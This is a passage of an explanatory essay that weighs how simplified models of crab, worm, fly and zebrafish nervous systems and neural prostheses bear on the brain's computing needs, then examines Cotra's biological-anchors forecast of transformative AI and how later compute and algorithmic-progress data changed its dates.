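Lillicrap and Kording may have been too pessimistic about finding compact explanations for some networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses cases in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly becomes able to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if a compact rule had replaced a long list of answers. But the paper describes the study of networks' internal mechanisms as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a general framework. Lillicrap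 and Kording also allow for compact explanations where the subject is simple.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, applies the same distinction to building intelligent machines. He argues that most of the brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts life knowing almost nothing useful and acquires its abilities by learning. If so, engineers would need to reproduce the learning process but not explain what any adult brain had learned. They could let the machine learn the rest, as developers already do with neural networks. Byrnes therefore thinks building a brain-like AI is much easier than understanding the brain.

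Several objections concern how much the brain learns. Many animals can walk or recognise danger soon after birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that much of animals' behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution has refined and the genome encodes. On that view, the brain's starting structure contains much of what makes learning fast, and engineers would have to reproduce it or find a substitute. Byrnes accepts that some regions are largely innate, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, which supply basic drives and rewards. He thinks a useful machine would need only some of their functions, but nobody knows which ones people need to learn language or to want to understand other people.

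The learning rules may also be more complex than the comparison with computer code suggests. A program can fit on a few pages partly because it relies on a programming language and a computer that already exist. The genome similarly relies on the chemistry of a living cell, so a short genetic instruction could set off a process that takes a lot of computation to simulate. The machinery that changes synapses is also among the hardest parts of the brain to observe. A modeller who follows Byrnes can ignore most details that matter only for an adult brain's particular memories, but has to be right about the chemical and electrical details that control learning.

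## What happens when simplified models are tested against real nervous systems?

In a few small animals, researchers can leave a detail out of a model and compare the result with the living circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models of worm, fish, fly, mouse and human brains from 0 to 3 on ten aspects of realism. No model scored highly on all ten, and some aspects were missing from every model. But several very simple models have predicted what real neurons do, and the cases where they fail suggest which details matter.

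### A rhythm in the crab's stomach

The crab circuit that Marder studies is part of a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach. One of its rhythms has three phases. First, a pacemaker group of three neurons fires a burst of spikes, which inhibits the other cells. When the burst ends, a neuron called LP fires, followed by a group of five to eight neurons called PY, and then the cycle repeats.

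In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder reduced this circuit to three model cells and simulated more than 20 million versions that differed in their cell properties and synaptic strengths. Many of these versions produced nearly the same rhythm despite being very different from one another.

Models of this kind leave out a great deal. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a model with three cells, one representing the whole pacemaker group and another representing all the PY neurons. Each cell is a single compartment with eight kinds of electrical current, and seven chemical synapses connect the cells. The model still produces the bursts in the right order.

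A model can produce the rhythm without ion channels. The circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* use abstract units whose activity rises and falls smoothly, and they have only 15 parameters. In one set of these circuits, which had to resemble the real rhythm in both order and timing, seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

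This mostly supports low estimates of computing power, because a model of such a circuit doesn't need to get every setting exactly right. But a modeller can't choose the settings independently. Suppose a rhythm requires two quantities whose product is 9. The pairs (1, 9) and (9, 1) both work, but their average, (5, 5), gives 25. Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging the ion channels of several working model neurons can similarly produce a neuron that behaves like none of them. Measuring one channel in one crab and another channel in a second crab may therefore not give a working model of either.

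Circuits that look alike can also respond differently to stress. Between 7 and 23 °C, the bursts in the crab's rhythm keep nearly the same relative timing. Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that at higher temperatures the timing varied more from animal to animal, and that with enough heat the rhythm stopped until the circuit cooled. A likely reason for the variation is that heat affects each type of ion channel by a different amount, so circuits that produce the same rhythm with different mixtures of channels change in different ways. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* reports that the crab's stomach and heart circuits both tolerate extreme acidity but respond to it differently.

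A model fitted to one crab at one temperature could therefore match its rhythm perfectly and still fail to predict what happens when the water warms. Our brains stay at nearly the same temperature, but their chemistry changes with sleep, hunger and stress, so a model that works in one of these states might not work in another.

These models also suggest which settings matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* adds a ninth current, controlled by neuromodulators, to each of the three cells, and finds that changing the synapses disrupts the rhythm less than changing the cells' own currents. Most estimates of the brain's computing power instead give each synapse its own weight and treat the cells as nearly identical. The crab circuit may be unusual, though, because its function is to maintain a rhythm that the currents inside its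 pacemaker cells help generate.

### The worm with a complete wiring map

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons by the traditional count. White and colleagues published its connectome, or wiring map, in 1986 after 15 years of work. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons and 600 gap junctions. The worm can crawl, search for food, follow temperatures and smells, sleep, and learn to avoid odours it associates with harm. The models described in a September 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues reproduced only a few of these behaviours.

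The open-source project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, simulates the worm C. elegans from its ion channels to its muscles. Its model can crawl, but in the version reviewed, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm can't adjust its movements to what it senses. OpenWorm also had to use many ion-channel measurements from other species, because researchers have recorded only a small subset of the worm's own channels.

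In BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, the body and surroundings affect the neurons too. The model includes 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, as a real one does. Removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement.

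The researchers compared five of the model's neurons with electrical recordings from real cells, and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Because they tuned the model to produce this resemblance, it is weak evidence that the model works as the worm does. BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and its only behaviour is this one kind of movement.

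A lack of computing power can't explain these gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes up to 4 million FLOP/s. At that rate, the worm's nervous system needs:

302 × 4×10⁶ ≈ 10⁹ FLOP/s

A single V100 processor could run a model ten thousand times as demanding.

Researchers don't have enough measurements of the worm. No one has recorded more than 90% of its neurons at once. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms, measured 1.7 times per second for 16 minutes. The 1986 wiring map combined parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. As with the crab's ion channels, combined measurements from different animals may not describe any real animal.

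The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring. Many fast connections depended on the packets that release neuropeptides, so these chemicals may not always be as slow as Carlsmith assumed.

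His low estimate of the computation they require could still be right. Some of the worm's fastest known peptides take seconds to have an effect, and even if every neuron in a human brain responded to a hundred chemicals a thousand times a second, the total would be only:

8.6×10¹⁰ neurons × 100 chemicals × 1,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This is above Carlsmith's best guess but within his range. The more serious problem is that a model without the peptides sends some signals to the wrong places, which a faster computer can't correct.

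Some researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling the biology. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate. The networks predicted only neural activity and did not model what the worm senses or does.

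Nobody has had the data to test a complete model of the worm, so the lack of a complete simulation is not strong evidence that brains are hard to simplify. The worm is also an odd basis for conclusions about larger brains, because few of its neurons seem to produce spikes and it relies unusually heavily on signals that don't cross synapses.

### Predicting motion detection in the fly

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and simple models of them have been more successful. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the pathways the fly uses to detect motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the number of synapses in each connection from the wiring map and used data on gene activity to determine which connections are excitatory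 and which are inhibitory.

The model left out gap junctions, neuromodulators, and spikes, though many of these neurons don't spike anyway. It treated almost every neuron as a single compartment. Cells of the same type shared settings, so only 734 numbers remained unknown: a resting voltage and a response speed for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each connected pair of types.

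Lappalainen and colleagues found these numbers without using any recordings of neural activity. They showed the network clips from an animated film and trained it until a second, smaller network could decode the direction and speed of movement from its activity. The second network received activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect the motion by itself. They trained 50 versions this way and compared them with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies.

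Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly when light gets brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the 50 versions was right for all 32, and the version that detected motion best was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions, while the cells that feed into them do not. One clear error was that the predicted response of Tm4 cells to brief flashes had the wrong sign.

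To find out which information mattered, they repeated the exercise with some of it missing:

- With the full wiring but random settings, the network still predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light, but not the responses to motion.
- With the connections but not the number of synapses in each, it could predict which cells respond to a particular direction, but not which direction they prefer.
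- When all the excitatory types shared one set of settings and all the inhibitory types shared another, its predictions were as poor as with random settings.

Differences between cell types matter a great deal in this circuit, but these tests didn't require any detail about dendrites. Models of the human cortex may need that detail. Many of the fly's visual neurons are so small that a single compartment describes them well, which is much less likely for a large pyramidal cell. The fly's circuit also does more than detect motion, and its other functions might require some of the parts missing from the model.

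### How far the wiring determines activity

The 50 versions had the same wiring and learned the same task, but they didn't all work in the same way. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in a real fly. In some versions it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the group that matched the fly did best, but its error was only about 1% lower than that of the worst group.

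Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network represents a real brain whose wiring researchers have mapped. The student network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and learns to reproduce what the teacher does. They found that two networks with the same wiring and the same task often still had different internal activity.

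A small example shows why. Suppose a signal x reaches an output through two neurons, A and B, and the output adds their activity. The wiring map shows the connections but not how strongly each neuron responds, so call these strengths a and b:

output = ax + bx

If the output is always 2x, then a + b = 2. Both neurons could have a strength of 1, or A could have a strength of 2 and B a strength of 0. The wiring and output are the same in both cases, but the neurons' activity differs. Recording A alone is enough to find both strengths, because b must be 2 − a.

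Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same remedy in their networks. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can make the student's activity agree with the teacher's, according to a talk summary on World Wide (2024), a website for scientific seminars. Their theory can also suggest which neurons to record first. Similarly, when Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions of the fly model in which the T4 cell preferred upward motion, two of the cell types that feed into it also had the correct preferences for brighter or dimmer light.

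Wiring predicts activity better when each neuron connects to only a few others. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the typical correlation between the original and reconstructed activity was 0.85. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. In the fly's brain, only about 0.01% of neuron pairs have a synapse between them.

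The ambiguity matters less if the goal is only to build a machine that does the task, because all 50 versions learned to detect motion, even those in which the T4 cell preferred the wrong direction.

### A whole fly brain with identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used even simpler neurons to model the whole central brain of the fly *Drosophila*. All 127,400 neurons are integrate-and-fire units that differ only in their connections. The model has one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse, which is the same for all of the roughly 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues set this strength so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis for feeding.

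The predictions depended on the real wiring. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation, but after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then tested 106 cell types in living flies, using genetic changes that let them activate chosen neurons with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them had one. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of those 14 types with only one false positive.

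The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, or 84% without the 106-type experiment. Some of its successes were surprising. Experiments confirmed its prediction that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to attraction would discourage feeding, but wouldn't stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. In the circuit that makes the fly groom its antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly.

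Two of the model's failures probably arise because it leaves out spontaneous firing and neuropeptides. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom probably works by silencing a cell that inhibits others, but neurons in the model never fire without input, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another neuron, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but had no important role in the model. Shiu and colleagues targeted Usnea alone and disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides. The effect was like silencing the whole neuron, so Usnea probably acts through a peptide that the model leaves out.

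Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The model also omits gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and the fly's internal state. *Connectomes*, a review of the uses of wiring maps, describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring that runs in a single state under assumed rules, as distinct from a twin of the living brain.

By Izhikevich's estimate for integrate-and-fire neurons, updating the model of the whole fly brain takes about 10⁹ FLOP/s, and updating a similar model of a human brain would take about 10¹⁵ at most. The fly results make it more plausible that neurons this simple could be enough for some of the brain's work. But extending a proboscis and grooming an antenna are short, mostly inborn responses. The model's synapses never change, so these experiments don't test learning.

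An even simpler model has worked for part of a young zebrafish's brain. In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons that help hold the eyes in position and modelled each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of its inputs. The model used one fish's wiring, but it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

Realistic movement in a simulated animal is much weaker evidence about its brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues published a virtual fly in 2025 that walks, flies and makes sharp turns like a real one. An artificial neural network learned to control its body by imitating recorded movements and by trial and error. Another virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, follows other flies using the visual network that Lappalainen and colleagues built, but most of its control system doesn't come from the wiring map. To judge a claim that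 someone has simulated a fly's brain, we need to know which parts of the behaviour depend on the mapped neurons, and whether silencing one of those neurons has the same effect as it does in a living fly.

### Devices in place of living tissue

Another kind of test replaces living tissue with a simple model and leaves the rest of the brain unchanged. Cochlear implants, the artificial ears that Hanson used as evidence, are the most successful example. In a healthy ear, thousands of hair cells turn vibrations into signals for about 30,000 nerve fibres. An implant replaces the hair cells with at most about two dozen electrodes. Its processor divides sound into frequency bands, tracks the loudness of each band, and sends electrical pulses of matching strength to the nerve.

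The sound processor in a cochlear implant does very little computation. If it samples sound 16,000 times a second and uses ten operations per sample for each of 20 frequency bands, it needs about 3 million operations per second. Yet many people who lost their hearing as adults can follow speech in a quiet room with an implant. Shannon and colleagues showed in 1995 that understanding speech requires surprisingly little detail. People with normal hearing understood sentences almost perfectly when they heard only three or four bands of noise, each varying in loudness with the same frequency band of the original speech.

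Implant users have much more trouble with background noise and melodies, so the missing detail matters for some of what an ear does. The inner ear is also a sense organ, not part of the brain, so there is no good reason to scale up from it to the brain.

Hippocampal prostheses come closer to replacing brain tissue. The hippocampus helps form new memories, and its signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues developed a statistical model that predicts CA1's spikes from CA3's, without representing the chemistry or structure of the cells between them. In 2011, they reported that stimulating CA1 with the model's predicted patterns improved rats' performance on a memory task after a drug had disrupted this pathway. In 2018, Hampson, Song and colleagues tried the approach in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for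 medical reasons. Stimulation based on each patient's own recordings improved their scores on memory tests by roughly 35%.

These patients still had a working hippocampus, and the device added to its signals without taking over its function. It also stimulated only a few places while the patients did specific tasks. The experiments therefore show that a crude model can produce useful signals, but they don't show that it could replace the hippocampus in everyday life.

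The main objection to all this evidence is that the rest of the brain adapts to the device. People with cochlear implants usually understand speech better after several months, as they learn to interpret the new signals. People born deaf generally do much better if they receive an implant in their first few years than as adults, when their brains adapt less easily. Some of the success therefore comes from the living tissue around the device, so the device's computation is a poor measure of the computation the missing part performed.

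Adaptation could also be an argument for simple models. If the brain can adjust to a crude replacement for one of its parts, the other parts evidently don't need exactly the signals they had before. But a machine made entirely of crude parts would have no living tissue to make up for their errors, so its designers would still need learning rules that could adapt to those errors as well as a patient's brain adapts to an implant.

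## Can the cost of running a brain be turned into a training cost and a date?

Ten V100 processors reached Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2020, but nobody had a program that would make them match a brain. To get a date from a run-time figure, a forecaster also needs to know how much computation is needed to produce the program and when somebody will be able to pay for that computation.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when it would be developed. She defines TAI roughly as a system that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, and she assumes that developers will produce it by machine learning. Each of her estimates of the training compute starts from a biological anchor and assumes the methods of 2020.

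### The computation in a human childhood

Her simplest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. She allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Fugaku could do that much computation in a month. That amount is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

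Cotra thinks this is far too low, mainly because machines need much more practice than people do. A person would need about a hundred of these 32-year lifetimes to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also give babies a rough grasp of faces, objects and language, which a machine would have to acquire some other way. She therefore puts the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

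At her price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $10 million and 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $10 billion. She argues that if so little compute were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have bought it already. She therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowers the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, most heavily at the low end. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

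### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra puts most weight on three anchors that treat transformative AI as a scaled-up version of the neural networks of 2020. For these, her central estimate of the compute needed to run the AI is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designers may do worse than evolution did. In a brief comparison, Christiano had found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, so Cotra's factor of ten is at the optimistic end of his range.

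The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra expects that one running 0.1 to 10 times a second would keep up with a person. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which implies 3×10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

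Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra's formula for the total is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person gets in one second, such as reading about four words. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed. In a worked case, she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which she drew from the behaviour of existing networks. With 3×10¹⁴ parameters, that comes to about 6.5×10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

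H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in each example. Roughly, it is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra calls this her biggest source of uncertainty and divides the possibilities into three ranges. The third column below gives the product of her central values. Her own medians, which combine a full probability distribution for each quantity, are lower.

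| Horizon | Typical example | Central values multiplied | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (1 second to 17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 2×10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium (17 minutes to 12 days) | 9 hours | 2×10³⁵ FLOP | 3×10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long (12 days to 32 years) | 1 year | 2×10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Fugaku would need more than two billion years for the medium-horizon median.

Her argument for long horizons begins with the claim that a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The usual training methods are far less efficient. Developers might have to train a model specifically to learn well, much as natural selection produced animals that learn well. Selection depended on how each animal fared over roughly a generation, so each training example might have to last months or years.

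There are several ways around this. People can reward a model for steps that they know will be useful later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model might also learn the short steps in a long chain of reasoning separately. Some skills learned on short tasks may extend to longer ones without further training, as someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length.

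Most training will probably mix short examples with long ones, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction q of the examples has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, summarizes the method in *Forecasting transformative AI* and calls this the most contentious part of the analysis among its technical reviewers. Some of them thought all the important tasks might have horizons at the short end of the range.

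A higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s raises training compute in two ways, because the model uses more computation on each example and, having more parameters, also needs more examples. With α = 0.8, multiplying the FLOP/s estimate by 10 multiplies the training compute by 10^1.8, or about 63. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s therefore gives estimates of training compute that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

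### The genome and the whole of evolution

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5×10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution didn't search through all possible brains. It searched through short genomes that build brains, and human designers might manage something similar. With one example per parameter and a horizon of about five years, the total is:

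10¹⁶ × (1.7×10⁸) × (7.5×10⁸) ≈ 10³³ FLOP

Cotra's median is 3×10³³. She doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact network, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks.

She also tests the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. If this takes a network with 3 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, her formula gives 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million. Under the genome anchor, the cost would be below $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way, which would be surprising if training one cost so little. She finds the genome more useful as a hint about how many of a large network's training examples need to be long.

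For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Nematodes, tiny worms such as *C. elegans*, are so numerous that they do about as much computation as all humans together. She treats them as the average ancestor, with 10²¹ alive at any time and 10⁴ FLOP/s each. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

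Scott Alexander's blog post reviewing the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹. Ahuja and Schmidt recalculated the anchor in 2023 and got an upper bound of 2×10⁴⁰, but warned that some of the inputs were uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

People sometimes treat this anchor as a ceiling, on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence and engineers should be able to do at least as well. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's training used less computation than a single second of evolution by her estimate, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first animals with neurons could. But the 10⁴¹ estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that the resulting error could be many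 orders of magnitude. The omission matters little for a model that learns from stored text, which takes little computation to supply, but much more for a plan to repeat natural selection, which would need a simulated world where animals could eat, compete and reproduce.

Cotra gives each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it best describes the least compute that would be enough:

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
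|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

She acknowledged that these weights are judgements and thought someone could reasonably give the last row 25%. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

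### When could anyone afford it?

A training requirement gives a date only when compared with the compute a developer could buy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the framework as using compute as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra forecasts that computation will get cheaper, algorithms will need less of it, and budgets will grow.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises a forecast that assumes the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. It also assumes that prices level off after about 50 years and algorithmic progress after about 45, and that spending on one training run can't exceed 1% of GDP. The forecast gives a 50% chance that the required computation will be affordable by about 2052. With the evolution anchor alone, that date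 is around 2090.

Karnofsky reports slightly later dates: a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In 2021, he estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would then cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the world's wealth. The forecast therefore depended almost entirely on how fast that cost would fall, but Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on the three trends.

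### Does the brain say anything about dates?

Yudkowsky criticized this approach in 2021, in an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He mainly objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses doesn't help predict when people will build human-level AI. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. If developers find a much better method than the one whose computing needs Cotra estimated, her parameters may describe things that the first successful system doesn't have.

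Yudkowsky also found the answer suspicious. Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and a 2020 report with a median around 2050 fits that pattern. Yudkowsky suggested that a model with so many adjustable inputs could easily produce whatever date feels reasonable.

Cotra argued that once a known method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. She did not assume that developers would use the methods in her calculation. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, gives this argument as his main reason for taking her approach seriously, although he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. On this reading, the 2050s are a soft upper bound, and a new method would only make the date earlier.

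A cost is an upper bound only if the method would work at that cost, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Systems from the same family of networks have since gone much further, but their developers also added new kinds of training, so their progress doesn't settle whether the unmodified design would have leveled off. Karnofsky had allowed for such changes. He expected something not too far from existing designs to be a strong contender, with decades for researchers to improve it.

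In response to Platt's joke, Karnofsky said the older forecasts were not so bad. He thought Moravec's looked impressive for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology nobody knew how to build, especially compared with the common view that AI was nowhere near. His reply counters the claim that such forecasts are always foolish, but it is not evidence for the anchors themselves.

The bounding argument also supports only part of the forecast. An upper bound is compatible with AI arriving in 2030, but Cotra's model also gave low probabilities for early dates. Those depend on the claim that methods that need less computing power are unlikely to work soon, which an upper bound doesn't establish. Cotra herself expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data and testing might hold developers back, and to underestimate it fifty years out,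 when someone would probably have found another route.

### What happened to the inputs

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the predicted date. The growth of compute is easier to check. Forecasters measure it as effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how much more efficiently newer algorithms use it.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that also counted the work AI systems would do in AI research before they could do everything. According to Alexander, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also predicted that AI would take only about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

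John Crox compared Davidson's inputs in 2025 with newer data from Epoch AI. In Alexander's account of this comparison, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. The observed growth has two parts:

3.6 (more computation) × 3.0 (better algorithms) ≈ 10.7

The number 3.6 refers here to both the total growth that the forecasters expected and the growth observed in computation alone. Crox's own headline figures were about 12 times a year for observed growth and 2.5 times a year for growth in Davidson's original model. By both comparisons, growth was much faster than either forecaster had assumed.

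About three quarters of the gap in Alexander's figures, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from different years until each matched AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The best one from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a system that doesn't exist yet.

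A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Her adjustment therefore explains only about a third of the error, and the rest was already in the study. Alexander attributes the study's error to its task, matching AlexNet, which had become easy and left little to improve. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

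That should also make us careful with the figure that replaced hers. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing models that differ in size, data and design. Predicting text better is also not the same as getting closer to transforming an economy.

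### Did the anchors matter?

When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of around 2030. Alexander finds it impressive that correcting one or two inputs would have made a forecast from 2020 look far-sighted six years later. He thinks the model may have worked as intended, by averaging several guesses about the computing power needed, or its result may just have been luck.

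But Crox also lowered the training compute required for human-level AI, from 10³⁶ to about 10³² effective FLOP. AI systems could by then probably automate between 1 and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and he took this as a sign that full automation was closer than Davidson had assumed. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the lower requirement is met nearly four years sooner. The date of 2030 therefore depends partly on replacing a requirement based on biological anchors with one inferred from what AI systems could do.

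A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, it reaches a requirement R after:

years = log(R ÷ 10²³) ÷ log g

| Anchor | Requirement | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
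| Medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates differ from Cotra's because growth in her model slows as budgets approach their limit, which pushes the more expensive anchors decades later. The faster trend could slow in the same way. If Ho and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress replaces the 3.0, the medium-horizon date could fall between 2029 and 2034.

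The choice of anchor affects the date. At the slower rate, switching between a short and a long horizon moves it by 13 years, while correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten. Alexander says that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes the model's answer, but this is because the higher and lower anchors happen to balance. Putting most weight on the long horizon would have given a noticeably later date.

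The brain's own FLOP/s matters less. Under the three network anchors, a tenfold change in the run-time figure moves the date by about three years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster. Going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range moves it by 13 years at the slower rate and seven at the faster.

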